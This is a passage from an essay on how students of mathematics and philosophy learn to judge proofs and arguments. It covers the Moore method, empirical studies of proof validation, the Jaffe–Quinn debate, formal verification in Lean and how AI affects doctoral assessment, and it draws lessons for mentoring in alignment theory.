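Andersen, Mikkel Willum Johansen and Henrik Kragh Sørensen studied this kind of learning in *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians* (2021) by interviewing a talented doctoral student, Adam, and his experienced supervisor, Thomas, about a research paper they had written together. Adam already knew the subject very well and was good at presenting it, but he had only just started his doctorate and had never written a paper for other researchers.

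Adam's first draft was very detailed, and he and Thomas spent two years revising it. One of their main aims was to adapt it to its readers, so they worked on how to attract a reader's interest and how to prepare the proofs for checking. Andersen and colleagues found that the final paper supports two types of checking, and that a reader can switch easily between them. This matters because a mathematician who knows the area may want only the plan of the argument, while one who doubts a particular step will want to go through it line by line.

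Adam needed Thomas to tell him what a stranger in the field would find obvious, doubtful or dull, rather than which statements were true. Thomas had learned this from years of reading, refereeing and being refereed, and he could pass it on by changing particular passages and giving his reasons, without stating a general rule. The case involves only one pair, with a strong student, so it shows how such learning can happen but not how often. The work on that single text also took two years, far longer than most alignment mentoring programs last.

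### What Thurston learned from other people

The topologist William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, described his own training in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). When he started graduate school at Berkeley, he had trouble imagining how he could prove a new and interesting theorem, and did not really understand what a proof was. He caught on gradually by going to seminars, reading papers and talking to other graduate students.

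Among other things, Thurston learned which results he could use without proving them. Every field has theorems and techniques that its members accept, and a newcomer can discover them by noticing what other papers quote without proof. At first he doubted whether some of these had really been established, but when he asked, people could give him an explanation or a proof, or send him to someone who could. He also learned that some published theorems were generally known to be false and some published proofs generally known to be incomplete. A student who relied only on the published literature would have had no way of knowing this.

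Thurston concluded that mathematical knowledge exists largely in the minds of the people working on a topic and in their dealings with each other. He thought people were not very good at checking the formal correctness of a proof, but quite good at noticing where one might be weak. If he was right, the supervisor is only one of the people who teach a student what a proof is, and the student can learn much of it by asking others. This requires enough people who have worked through the arguments themselves, and a small field like alignment theory may have only a handful of them on any topic.

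### How far mathematicians share the standard

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden tested whether undergraduates could recognize a proof. Eight mathematics majors read four arguments that other students had written for a theorem about multiples of 3. At first, slightly fewer than half of their judgments were correct. By the end of the interviews, after rereading and reconsidering the arguments, they were right about four times in five. The Seldens thought the students focused on surface features and had a very limited ability to tell whether an argument was a proof.

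One of the four arguments went straight from *n* × *n* = 3*x* to the conclusion that *n* is a multiple of 3. The step is true, and a research paper could omit its justification, but here it is what the author was supposed to prove. The same step also fails for some numbers other than 3. For example, 6 × 6 = 36 is a multiple of 4, but 6 is not. A student cannot learn a list of permitted omissions, because whether an omission is acceptable depends on the proof.

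Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians for *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012). The undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features. The mathematicians more often looked back and forth between consecutive lines, which suggests they were trying to work out the unstated reason one line followed from the other. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

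For *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs. When they doubted a step, they sometimes constructed a rigorous proof of it, sometimes reasoned informally and sometimes tried examples. A reader who is unsure whether every odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8 might try 9, 25 and 49, see the reason and move on. The mathematicians also checked differently depending on whether a student or another mathematician had written the argument. This is sensible if a colleague who skips a step probably knows how to fill it in, while a student may not. It also means that doctoral students can't learn the standard for publication just by seeing how teachers grade homework.

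The best evidence of disagreement comes from *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), in which Inglis, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge an argument from undergraduate calculus. The argument starts from the familiar rule for integrating powers of *x*, which works for every power *k* except −1:

∫ *x*^*k* d*x* = *x*^(*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1) + *c*

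Since *c* can be any constant, we can subtract 1/(*k* + 1) from the right-hand side and absorb the difference into *c*. This gives (*x*^(*k* + 1) − 1)/(*k* + 1) + *c*. As *k* approaches −1, the function under the integral sign approaches 1/*x*, and the fraction approaches ln *x*, the natural logarithm. (For *x* = 2 and *k* = −0.99, the fraction is about 0.696, and ln 2 is about 0.693.) The argument's conclusion, that the integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* + *c*, is correct.

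About 27% of the mathematicians judged the argument valid, and the rest judged it invalid. The argument assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which isn't always true. For example, a function with height *n* between 0 and 1/*n*, and zero everywhere else, has an area of 1 under it for every *n*. But as *n* grows, the spike narrows past any given point, so the limit is zero everywhere and the area under it is 0.

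The assumption holds in the calculus argument. Between 1 and any fixed positive number, the largest difference between *x*^*k* and 1/*x* shrinks to zero as *k* approaches −1. Mathematicians call this uniform convergence, and it guarantees that the areas converge too. Someone who has taken a first course in analysis could fill the gap in a few lines. The mathematicians therefore disagreed about whether an author could leave those lines out, not about whether the theorem was true.

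Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when the researchers showed them another mathematician's reason for rejecting it, so careless reading alone cannot explain the split. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

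Weber and Jennifer Czocher found more agreement in *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof* (2019). They asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid, but disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. They regarded the disputed arguments as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. The two studies are compatible if mathematicians agree on ordinary proofs and disagree about a minority of cases. A student can then learn most of the standard from almost any competent supervisor, but will also pick up that supervisor's position on the disputed cases, perhaps without realizing that it is disputed.

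### The dispute over speculative mathematics

In the early 1990s, ideas from theoretical physics were leading to striking mathematical claims faster than anyone could prove them. In their 1993 essay *"Theoretical Mathematics"*, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn asked whether this was dangerous. They used "theoretical" to mean speculative, by analogy with theoretical physics, where experimenters later test the theorists' ideas. They thought rigorous proof played the role in mathematics that experiment plays in physics.

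Jaffe and Quinn wanted mathematicians to label speculation clearly rather than avoid it, and to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. Otherwise, they argued, a theorist could claim a result and move on without working out the details. Others would have little reason to fill them in, because the credit had already gone, and nobody could safely build on the result. They thought students and young researchers were especially likely to be misled, since newcomers find it hardest to tell which claims are solid. Their cautionary examples included the Italian school of algebraic geometry and Thurston, whose major theorem about three-dimensional spaces became famous well before a full proof was published.

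Thurston replied with *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, in which he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought the question of how they prove theorems was the wrong place to start. Proofs advance understanding, but so do explanations, pictures, questions and conversation.

He supported this with a story from early in his career, when he worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved strong theorems and wrote them up in a conventional style, for readers who already knew much of the background. Within a few years, people were leaving the field, and he heard that some mathematicians were advising students not to enter it because he was clearing out all the problems. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to avoid the same outcome by putting much of his effort into lectures, notes and background theory,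 so that others could learn to think about the subject and prove things themselves.

The *Bulletin* also printed replies from more than a dozen others. Michael Atiyah accepted some of Jaffe and Quinn's points but objected to their general tone. He thought mathematics had to leave room for new ideas, which in their creative phase were likely to be as dubious as those of some great periods in the past.

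Other mathematicians later published full proofs of Thurston's theorem, and Grigori Perelman proved the much more general conjecture behind it, so Thurston's judgment about what was true was excellent. This doesn't refute Jaffe and Quinn, who worried about many people with worse judgment doing the same thing. The foliation story is one person's account of why others left a field, but it does show that a supervisor who teaches only how to write a rigorous proof leaves out something important, because Thurston's foliation papers did too little to help others enter the subject.

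Jaffe and Quinn's advice about labels is easy to apply to alignment papers, which often combine a theorem with a conjecture about real systems. A mentor can insist that a student mark where the theorem ends and the conjecture begins.

### What a computer can check

Thurston observed that a computer program must meet a standard of correctness perhaps a hundred times stricter than mathematicians demand of a proof before it will run at all. Lean applies that stricter standard to mathematics. Its users translate definitions, theorems and proofs into code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before it.

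Formalizing a research proof is a substantial project. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, met Maryna Viazovska and began to formalize her proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. The work became the basis of his master's thesis. As is usual, the team first wrote a detailed "blueprint" in ordinary mathematical language to guide the formal version. A student who does this has to fill every gap in the published proof and learns which ones were easy.

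Once Lean has accepted a proof, there is very little doubt that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Someone translating the calculus argument into Lean would have to justify swapping the limit and the integral, either directly or by citing a theorem. A successful translation would show that the gap can be filled, but the 109 mathematicians disagreed about whether the original argument was already a proof without that justification.

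Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A correct Lean proof can therefore show that two different numbers have a difference of zero. A theorem about all objects with certain properties is also true, but worthless, if no such object exists. Experienced users know about these problems, but the program can't determine which theorem they meant to prove.

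Finding the right definition can be a research problem in itself. In a talk abstract on Florida State University's *AI and mathematical research* page, Michael Rothgang of the University of Bonn describes the attempt to formalize differential geometry, the study of smooth curved spaces. He notes that finding the correct general definition is already a "non-trivial mathematical question". Alignment theorists have the same difficulty with rival definitions of shutdown, and formalizing these in the proof assistant Lean would not settle which one to use.

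A checked proof may also teach a reader very little. According to Koberda, formal verification establishes whether a statement follows from specified assumptions, but not why the argument works, what its main ideas are or what the result means. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen Harvard mathematicians afterward for *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*. Some complained that AI-generated proofs can lack proper citations and thorough explanations, which makes them hard to evaluate.

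In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications. The center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, not replace it. It says authors are responsible for their claims even when a computer has checked them, and it describes turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution. Adam and Thomas did similar work on their paper. Computers have reduced the need to judge whether a gap in a proof can be filled, but somebody still has to judge what a human reader needs to see.

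### What a finished thesis now proves about its author

Until recently, a strong thesis suggested to examiners that its author had technical skill, persistence, knowledge of the field and some independence. Koberda argues that AI has weakened this inference even for students who never use it, because a reader usually can't tell from a finished proof how much human work went into it.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich takes the argument further in *The Dialectical Theorem*, a published conversation with Koberda (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026). He calls the written thesis a "nearly perfect proxy" for the years of work behind it, and says that the connection between producing a written argument and understanding it has now fallen to zero. For the sake of argument, he assumes that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and an AI can solve together. He does not believe this is true today,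 so the claim is too strong as a description of 2026. Even before AI, the thesis was not quite as reliable as he suggests, because readers could not see how much the supervisor had helped.

Koberda's more useful distinction for supervisors is between productive and premature "offloading", which means handing a mental task to a machine. Offloading is productive when it removes drudgery and leaves the student's competence intact, and premature when the student would have become competent by doing the task. Adam's revisions are an example. An AI model could now shorten an overlong draft in a minute, and a mathematician with twenty years' experience would lose little by letting it. A first-year student would get a better paper but miss two years of learning what readers can fill in for themselves.

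Koberda suggests that students should work in two modes. In the independent mode, they would work without AI whenever the aim is to build or test their ability to do something that AI might otherwise do for them. In the augmented mode, they could use AI freely, even aggressively, for research. He concedes that learning which tasks belong in which mode will probably take years of evidence and experience. Kontorovich thinks that students can usually tell when they are cheating themselves. Koberda suspects that people acquire this skill by training as mathematicians, in which case beginners are the least likely to have it.

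There is less agreement about what a thesis should contain. Koberda would ordinarily still require a substantive mathematical contribution. He would also have the student explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from the work, which tasks the student gave to machines, and how the student checked the results. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to abandon an "ownership culture" based on being first to prove things. In their view, a thesis need not contain the first proof of anything, because its originality can lie in ideas, methods, questions, connections or synthesis.

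Their proposal no longer penalizes a student whose theorem a model could have proved, but "synthesis" is much more a matter of opinion than a new theorem, which examiners could recognize with reasonable agreement. Koberda sees the same danger in his own proposals. If senior mathematicians can simply declare whose work shows taste, patronage and personality cults could get worse, so he wants several evaluators, several kinds of evidence and standards that are as transparent as possible.

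### Examinations and the defense

If the thesis is weaker evidence of what students understand, departments need another way to assess it. Glickenstein proposes keeping the existing examinations and adding questions that test judgment directly. Written qualifying examinations would normally remain free of AI. Perhaps 20 to 30 percent of each exam would ask students to find the flaw in a proof, repair a theorem with a missing condition, compare two definitions or explain how a proof is organized.

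In one of his sample questions, a student claims that if a sequence of functions converges at every point, and their integrals also converge, then the convergence must be uniform. The examinee has to evaluate the claim, give a counterexample if it is false and state a true theorem close to it. The functions *x*, *x*², *x*³, ..., for *x* between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. At every point below 1 the powers shrink to zero, and at 1 they stay equal to 1. The area under *x*^*n* is 1/(*n* + 1), which also shrinks to zero, so the integrals converge to the integral of the limit. But for every *n*, there are points just below 1 where *x*^*n* is still close to 1, so the largest difference from the limit never shrinks. The nearby true theorem goes in the other direction. If continuous functions converge uniformly on a bounded interval, then their integrals converge. This fact was missing from the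 calculus argument that divided the 109 mathematicians.

A student could memorize the proof of that theorem and still fail this question. Glickenstein suggests similar questions for oral examinations, such as where a proof uses a particular hypothesis, which lemma is central to the argument and what the student would try if the approach failed. In courses, he would have students ask an AI system for a proof, mark the unsupported steps and replace them with valid ones. Kontorovich would rather not spend course time teaching students to prompt AI, because he thinks they will learn that on their own. The two positions are compatible, because Glickenstein's exercise mostly teaches students to read proofs skeptically.

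Glickenstein has no trial showing that these questions predict who becomes a good mathematician. He notes that there is very little research on qualifying examinations and limited evidence about which practices work. But the Seldens' interviews give some reason to expect the practice to help, since their students improved a good deal just by going back over the arguments.

He also doubts that departments can rely on rules about AI. Most university policies tell students what they may use and must disclose, and work only if students comply. The defense, by contrast, changes what the examiners can see. Glickenstein wants it to test "mathematical ownership", meaning that students should be able to explain what they used AI for, what they checked and discarded, and why the final argument is correct. Koberda would have examiners change a hypothesis and ask what no longer holds, or ask the student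 to reconstruct part of an argument on the spot.

This would be a big change in American departments. Kontorovich describes the usual defense as "a nice, easy talk", because a competent supervisor has already decided that the thesis is good enough. The British viva is more independent of the supervisor, so it is better suited to what Koberda and Glickenstein want. In either country, examiners would have to be willing to fail someone whose written thesis was flawless.

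Oral examinations also have faults. Koberda warns that personality, language, disability and nerves can all affect performance, and does not want the defense to be the only test of authenticity. Kontorovich agrees that speaking ability, confidence and even good looks will give some people an unfair advantage, and sees no way to eliminate this completely. Etingof and Gerovitch would add oral tests to supervised written ones to get better evidence of what students have mastered, but do not expect this to prevent all dishonesty.

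Twenty-four mathematicians discussed the future of the doctorate at Harvard on 17 and 18 September 2026, and a panel of graduate students and postdocs gave their views. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) offers the group's recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department. The October summit took a similar approach to careers after the degree. It recommended that hiring committees look beyond research articles, for example to broad knowledge, new questions and skill in formalization. It also called for crediting the expertise people gain by finding a proof independently, even if AI has produced an overlapping one. Students will have more reason to work through proofs themselves if the people who hire them value that work.

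Etingof and Gerovitch also propose a way for groups to practice checking proofs. A faculty member and several students would discuss a problem while the students took notes. The faculty member would then ask an AI system to respond to the notes, and the students would divide up the response, check it and argue about it. Because the discussion comes before the AI's response, everyone has their own ideas to compare with it.

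Much of this testing can take place in ordinary supervision. Kontorovich says he can quickly tell when a student has copied down what an AI system produced without really arguing with it. When he asks basic questions at their next weekly meeting, the student often hasn't considered them. He sometimes saw this before AI too, though perhaps less often. A supervisor who asks such questions every week for several years will know far more about what a student understands than examiners can learn in an afternoon, but will also be less independent.

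## What do students gain and lose by proving everything themselves?

A student who has to prove a theorem at the blackboard, while classmates look for mistakes, can't get far with a borrowed argument. Robert Lee Moore, who taught at the University of Texas from 1920 to 1969, based his teaching on this. In what mathematicians now call the Moore method, students prove every result themselves, without lectures, books or help. Moore's subject was point-set topology, which treats shapes as sets of points and studies properties, such as being in one piece, that don't depend on distances or angles.

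Moore had learned this way himself. As a teenager he worked through a calculus textbook with the proofs covered, and uncovered them line by line only when he got stuck. *The Beginnings of the R. L. Moore School of Topology* (Lewis, 2024) also describes how Moore's teacher George Halsted later asked him whether one of David Hilbert's axioms for geometry followed from the others. Halsted did not mention that a mathematician in Chicago had already proved that it did. Moore found a simpler proof, and as a teacher he encouraged his own students to discover results already in print.

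### Inside the classroom

Moore usually taught five courses at once, from calculus up to research, and looked for talent in the lower ones. Mary Ellen Rudin, later a leading topologist, met him at a registration table on her first day at the university in 1941. She told Albers and Reid in *An Interview With Mary Ellen Rudin* that she and Moore talked for a long time, and she later supposed he had been listening for whether she used "if" and "then" correctly. He taught her mathematics the next day and every semester until she finished her doctorate.

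Robert Lee Moore preferred topology students who knew little about the subject. Raymond Wilder, his first doctoral student at Texas, wrote in his obituary, *Robert Lee Moore, 1882-1974* (1976), that Moore might discourage applicants who had already studied the theory of functions, because they would probably know some of the topology. He virtually forbade students in the topology course to take related courses, and he ruled out reading about topology. "What does information amount to compared to power?" he asked one prospective student. Lewis thinks his main concern was that a student who knew too much would spoil the course for everyone else. Moore did not ban reading in all his courses, since he used a calculus textbook for many years.

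Moore's topology course followed his 1916 paper, which derives 52 theorems from a few axioms. He put definitions and theorems on the board, and the students, who were not allowed to read the paper, went away to look for proofs.

Paul Halmos, who was not one of Moore's students, describes how Moore ran his classes in MacTutor's *Paul Halmos describes the Moore method*. Moore would ask one student after another to prove Theorem 1. If nobody could, he moved on to Theorem 2, and if nobody could prove anything, he dismissed the class. Once he knew who was strongest, he called on the weakest student first, which kept the best student from giving all the proofs and made the others anxious not to stay at the bottom. When a proof contained a mistake, the rest of the class had to point it out and, if they could, correct it. Students who were still working on a theorem often left the room while somebody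 else proved it. Halmos repeats a story about one who glimpsed a helpful diagram through an open door, became upset, and refused to present the proof it had suggested.

Rudin's memories are largely the same, though she never left the room herself. Most of the time, nobody in her small graduate class had the day's theorem ready. Moore did not give the proof, so they talked about politics or life instead. She also remembered how the order in which Moore called on students hurt one of them. The sixth member of her group was "a very smart guy" but could not compete with the other five. Moore always called on him first, then had one of the others show him how to do it correctly, and he soon dropped out. Moore had been using Rudin to correct other students this way since her undergraduate classes, and she called herself "the killer."

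### One theorem and its proof

Theorem 15 was the best-known obstacle in the course. Wilder recalled that proving it more or less admitted a student to doctoral work, and that "He proved Theorem 15" was enough of a recommendation at any university where Moore's former students taught. The theorem uses three definitions that rely on the undefined word "region", which for this example can mean the inside of any circle in the ordinary plane.

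- A point *P* is a limit point of a set if every region containing *P* also contains some other point of the set.
- A set is connected if, however you split it into two non-empty parts, at least one part contains a limit point of the other.
- A domain is a connected set in which every point has a region around it that lies entirely inside the set.

Theorem 15 states that an arc, an unbroken curve that never crosses itself, can join any two points *A* and *B* of a domain without leaving the domain. A student might start with the easier step of showing that a finite chain of regions leads from *A* to *B*. All the regions must lie inside the domain, and each must overlap the next.

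To prove this, let *H* be the set of points in the domain that such a chain can reach from *A*, and let *K* be the rest. *H* contains *A*. Suppose *K* is not empty. Because the domain is connected, one of the two sets must contain a limit point *P* of the other.

If *P* is in *H*, some chain ends in a region containing *P*. That region also contains a point of *K*, because *P* is a limit point of *K*. But then the same chain reaches a point that no chain can reach, which is a contradiction.

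If *P* is in *K*, some region around *P* lies inside the domain. This region contains a point *Q* of *H*, because *P* is a limit point of *H*. Some chain reaches *Q*, and its last region overlaps this one at *Q*. Adding this region extends the chain to *P*, which is again a contradiction. So *K* is empty, and a chain reaches *B*.

In the ordinary plane, the rest is easy, because you can choose a point in each overlap, join these points with straight lines and cut out any loops. But Moore's axioms are stated only in terms of points and regions, so his students had no straight lines to use. They had to construct the arc from finer and finer chains, each inside the one before, making sure that none doubled back on itself.

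Moore also gave students false statements, and Rudin thought at least half of his statements were false. His lists mixed easy problems with hard ones and solved problems with unsolved ones, without labels. Suppose a list included the statement that any two points of a *connected set* can be joined by an arc inside the set, without requiring the set to contain a region around each of its points. The curve *y* = sin(1/*x*), for *x* greater than 0 and up to 1, together with the point (0, 0), is a counterexample. As *x* shrinks toward 0, the curve swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often and passes as close as you like to (0, 0), so the set is connected. No arc in the set can reach (0, 0) from the curve, because it would have to make infinitely many full swings and still settle to a height of 0. The chain proof fails for this set at the step that draws a region around *P* inside the domain. A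 student who finds the counterexample learns why the definition of a domain requires a region around each point, and is less likely to forget that condition than someone who has only read the definition.

### What Moore's students gained

Rudin credited Moore with giving her a confidence that she still had in her sixties. "You give me the definitions, and I'll solve the problem," she told her interviewers, adding that thousands of failures had not made her any less confident. In her thesis, she solved one of the unsolved problems on Moore's lists by finding a counterexample to a well-known conjecture, and she became famous for constructing other counterexamples. Like the students in the story about Littlewood and the disguised Riemann hypothesis, Moore's students could attack a hard problem without its reputation putting them off.

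Moore's students also learned to look for gaps. In *The Genesis of the Moore Method*, Zitarelli (2021) describes how Edward Huntington, a Harvard specialist in axioms, presented a set of axioms to the American Mathematical Society in 1912 and 1913. Moore pointed out that it needed two more. J. R. Kline, Moore's first doctoral student, worked out the theorems and examples involving the new axioms and became a co-author of the paper. George Hallett, Moore's second doctoral student, went into politics and government. More than fifty years later, he still thought the training helped him notice when the parts of a bill didn't fit together.

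Moore supervised fifty doctorates between 1916 and 1969. Three of his students became presidents of the American Mathematical Society and five became presidents of the Mathematical Association of America, with two holding both offices. Three were members of the National Academy of Sciences. Devlin (2015) cites a national survey of people who earned mathematics doctorates between 1950 and 1959. Those from Tulane, the university with the highest average, had published 6.3 papers each, and those from Harvard 5.44. Moore's students from the same years averaged 7.1.

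That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Only twelve of Moore's fifty students are from those years, according to a list compiled by the topologist Ben Fitzpatrick on the University of Texas at Austin website. Two or three prolific authors could therefore account for the difference. The comparison also sets Moore's students against the average for whole departments, which include students of less successful supervisors. All six society presidents were also among Moore's first twenty students. The last thirty included productive mathematicians but no presidents, though Moore was still using the method. If the method alone had produced the six presidents, we might have expected it to produce a few more.

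### What they did not know

When Rudin finished her doctorate, she had never seen a mathematics paper. By her own account, she knew no algebra and did not know what an analytic function was, though this is a standard graduate topic. She could prove many theorems about differentiation but was not sure that her calculus course had taught her the derivative of sin *x*. She said she "felt cheated" because she had a doctorate but had "never really been to graduate school". She thought that how good Moore's students became depended on how quickly they learned what they had missed after leaving him.

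Rudin did not know the standard vocabulary either. She had learned Moore's private terms and wrote her thesis and first few papers in them. Two other mathematicians, Pixley and Roy, later struggled through the thesis and published a much simpler description of its main technique, which now carries their names. The doctoral student Adam spent two years learning to write for other mathematicians, which Rudin had to learn after she graduated.

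Some of Moore's other students who had successful academic careers had similar regrets. According to the University of Texas at Austin list, they called their training a mixed blessing and wished they had learned more, especially the algebraic methods that had become important in topology. Most of those who supervised doctoral students made sure their own students learned some algebra. Halmos was harsher, and thought only the greatest students overcame the handicap of having studied with Moore.

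Not reading also leads people to repeat work. Anna Mullikin, Moore's third doctoral student, proved an important theorem in her thesis, but Zygmunt Janiszewski had published it years earlier in a Polish journal. Lewis suggests the Americans must have been surprised to find that several of their results were not new. The students still got practice finding proofs, and few Americans at that time would have seen the Polish journals anyway. In a fast-moving field, though, a student who repeats known work may lose the credit they need to get their next job.

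Rudin did not use the Moore method with her own students. She lectured, gave them two or three problems she thought they could solve, and wanted them to know as much as possible about what others had done. She noticed that they were not always as confident as she had been. R. H. Bing, who studied alongside her, always used the method. Rudin thought it worked very well for Bing and some others, who combined it with teaching students to read. She added that, fortunately, nobody did it exactly Moore's way.

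### The students Moore refused to teach

Moore was a segregationist who refused to teach Black students. The University of Texas did not admit African Americans until 1950, and none took a class from Moore in the nineteen years he taught after that. Vivienne Malone-Mayes enrolled in 1962 and became the first Black woman to earn a mathematics doctorate there. In a 1975 speech described in Baylor Magazine's *A Remarkable Legacy*, she recalled that one professor (Moore) had barred her from his class because he did not teach Black students. She also could not become a teaching assistant, and she could not join her supervisor and classmates when they discussed mathematics over coffee, because the café did not serve Black people. She sometimes caught parts of the conversation as they crossed the picket line outside. She felt that such exclusions had limited her mathematical maturity, as we would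 expect if students learn judgment largely from the people around them.

Nothing about Moore's method required him to refuse to teach Black students. Kline, at the University of Pennsylvania, supervised two Black mathematicians, D. W. Woodard and W. W. S. Claytor. In a 1933 letter to Moore, Kline called Claytor's thesis "perhaps the best that I have ever had done under my direction". Moore cited the work of both men in a later report on his own influence. In 2020 the University of Texas at Austin decided to remove Moore's name from the building that houses its mathematicians, and The Texas Tribune (2020) cited his refusal to teach Black students in its report on the decision.

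Moore also told his women students that women were inferior, yet six of his fifty doctoral students were women. Rudin had no doubt he supported her. He told her in detail about two earlier women he considered failures because they had not continued in research, and she took this as his way of making sure she continued.

### Method or selection?

Wilder argued that Moore's career had disproved the common belief that creative mathematical ability is a rare genetic accident. Some of Moore's students came from unlikely backgrounds. Bing had been a high school teacher and football coach, and Gordon Whyburn and F. Burton Jones began as chemists. Wilder had come to Texas to study actuarial mathematics, and Moore did not really accept him until Wilder had proved Theorem 15.

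But the same stories show how heavily Moore's students were selected. Moore taught large numbers of undergraduates for half a century, picked out the promising ones and produced about one doctorate a year. The course also selected students, because anyone who could not find proofs alone would do badly and probably leave. Passing Theorem 15 may have taught students how to do research, or it may mainly have identified those who already could. Rudin said there were "plenty of male failures", but no one seems to have counted the people who started and gave up, so we can't work out how often the method succeeded.

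Most of Moore's early students were also not complete beginners. Seventeen of the first twenty-seven had a bachelor's degree before they took a course from him. Rudin, who had met no other mathematics that might interfere, said that Moore "almost never got anybody like that". If the method works only on complete beginners, most of his early successes are hard to explain. But he did need students who had not already seen the proofs he would ask them for.

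### Later versions for undergraduates

Most of the systematic evidence comes from courses that teachers now call inquiry-based. These usually keep the list of problems and the student presentations but drop much of the competition, and many encourage students to work together. For example, in a first-year course at Birmingham, described by its teacher on the Advance HE website, students solve problems without reference material, present their solutions and comment on each other's.

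Sandra Laursen and colleagues compared inquiry-based and traditional courses in *Benefits for Women and Men of Inquiry-Based Learning in College Mathematics* (2014), which covered more than 100 course sections at four American universities. Students in the inquiry-based sections reported greater gains. Women reported learning less than men in the traditional courses, but not in the inquiry-based ones.

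Estrella Johnson and colleagues found almost the opposite in *Inquiry and Gender Inequity in the Undergraduate Mathematics Classroom* (2020). They analyzed the test scores of 522 abstract algebra students. Men did better than women in the inquiry-oriented classes, but not in the other classes.

Both results can be right. Laursen's team relied heavily on what students said they had gained, while Johnson's team tested what students knew, and students can gain confidence without gaining as much knowledge, as Rudin did to an extreme degree. The courses also differed, and a class discussion can favor whoever talks most. Neither team assigned students to courses at random. Both studied undergraduates learning established material, so their findings offer little evidence about whether a doctoral student should avoid reading, or who will go on to do good research.

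### The need for a list of theorems

The method depended on Moore's list of theorems. He knew that the theorems in his 1916 paper were true, that they followed from the axioms and that a student could reach each one from those before it. The subject suited the method unusually well. As Lewis points out, a student who knew calculus could start with only what Moore wrote on the board and use pictures of the plane as a guide.

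Moore could therefore wait when nobody had a proof. He knew that one existed, and the class could talk about politics until somebody found it. He could include false statements because he knew which ones they were, and he could tell a student who was nearly there from one who was lost. Even with unsolved problems, he knew what people had already tried, and students usually met these problems after years of practice on solved ones.

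Moore's list of theorems came out of research. He credited one proof in the 1916 paper to Kline, then his student, so he was probably trying out the theorems on his classes while he was still working on them. A teacher can therefore teach this way before the subject is finished, as long as they stay some distance ahead of the students.

Alignment theory has no list like this for its central questions. Suppose a mentor gives a newcomer a definition of safe shutdown and asks for a proof that some kind of agent satisfies it. If the student has no proof after three months, they may have missed an idea, the statement may be false, or the definition may be the wrong one. The mentor can't tell which, and a ban on reading would make things worse, because somebody may already have published the objection that explains the failure. Moore taught students to keep trying by staying silent, but a mentor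 who did the same here could leave a student attempting an impossible proof.

Mentors can still use the method on the settled parts of the field. They could state the assumptions behind Thornley's shutdown theorem, hide the proof and ask students to find it, or remove one assumption and ask for a counterexample. Probability, logic and decision theory offer longer sequences of theorems to prove. Students would get practice in proof this way, and perhaps some of Rudin's confidence, but little practice in deciding whether the assumptions describe a real AI system. The ban on help would also depend on students' willingness to keep to it, since an AI model can now produce many such proofs in minutes.

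H. H. Mitchell, one of Moore's colleagues at Pennsylvania, used a version of the method that needs no secret list. Hallett remembered that Mitchell handed out a published textbook on functions of real variables and asked the class to go through every proof, decide whether it was sound and, if it was not, explain why. The students then argued about it. They could read as much as they liked, and Mitchell did not have to know in advance that every proof was sound. An alignment mentor could run the same course with recent papers.

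## How do philosophy students learn to argue through objections?

H. H. Mitchell's class, which argued over every proof in a published textbook, would have felt familiar to a philosophy student. Philosophers have few proofs to check, so students learn mostly by defending a claim while others look for reasons to reject it. The routine changes little from the first undergraduate essay to the doctoral thesis. A student writes an argument, somebody objects, and the student either answers the objection or revises or abandons the argument.

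### The tutorial

Oxford undergraduates write essays on set questions and discuss each essay with a tutor, alone or in a very small group. *How to write your philosophy essay*, an Oxford tutor's guide for students, asks for a definite answer with reasons, though the answer need not be original or one the student feels sure of. After a week's reading, most students have a muddle of half-understood arguments, and new objections only add to it. Once they have committed to an answer, they can consider how each objection bears on it.

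In a traditional Oxford tutorial, the student reads an essay aloud and the tutor interrupts. In Arcadia University's *What To Expect From an Oxford Tutorial*, a visiting student describes two politics tutorials. One tutor worked this way and never collected the essays. The other wanted them by email 24 hours ahead and marked them up with comments and questions. William MacAskill, who taught ethics at Oxford, also asked for a "map" of the possible positions, with the main arguments for each and the replies to them, so his students had to think of objections before he raised any.

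After the discussion, the student mainly revises the view itself. The Oxford guide treats the essay as a snapshot of the student's thinking, and the discussion should improve that thinking.

### Ryle and the BPhil

Gilbert Ryle, who became a professor at Oxford in 1945, thought three years on a single problem did not prepare doctoral students to teach. He proposed a two-year graduate degree, the BPhil, which combined written examinations with a short thesis. According to the University of Oxford's *History of Oxford Philosophy*, the degree began in 1946, and its graduates helped staff the philosophy departments of Britain's new universities.

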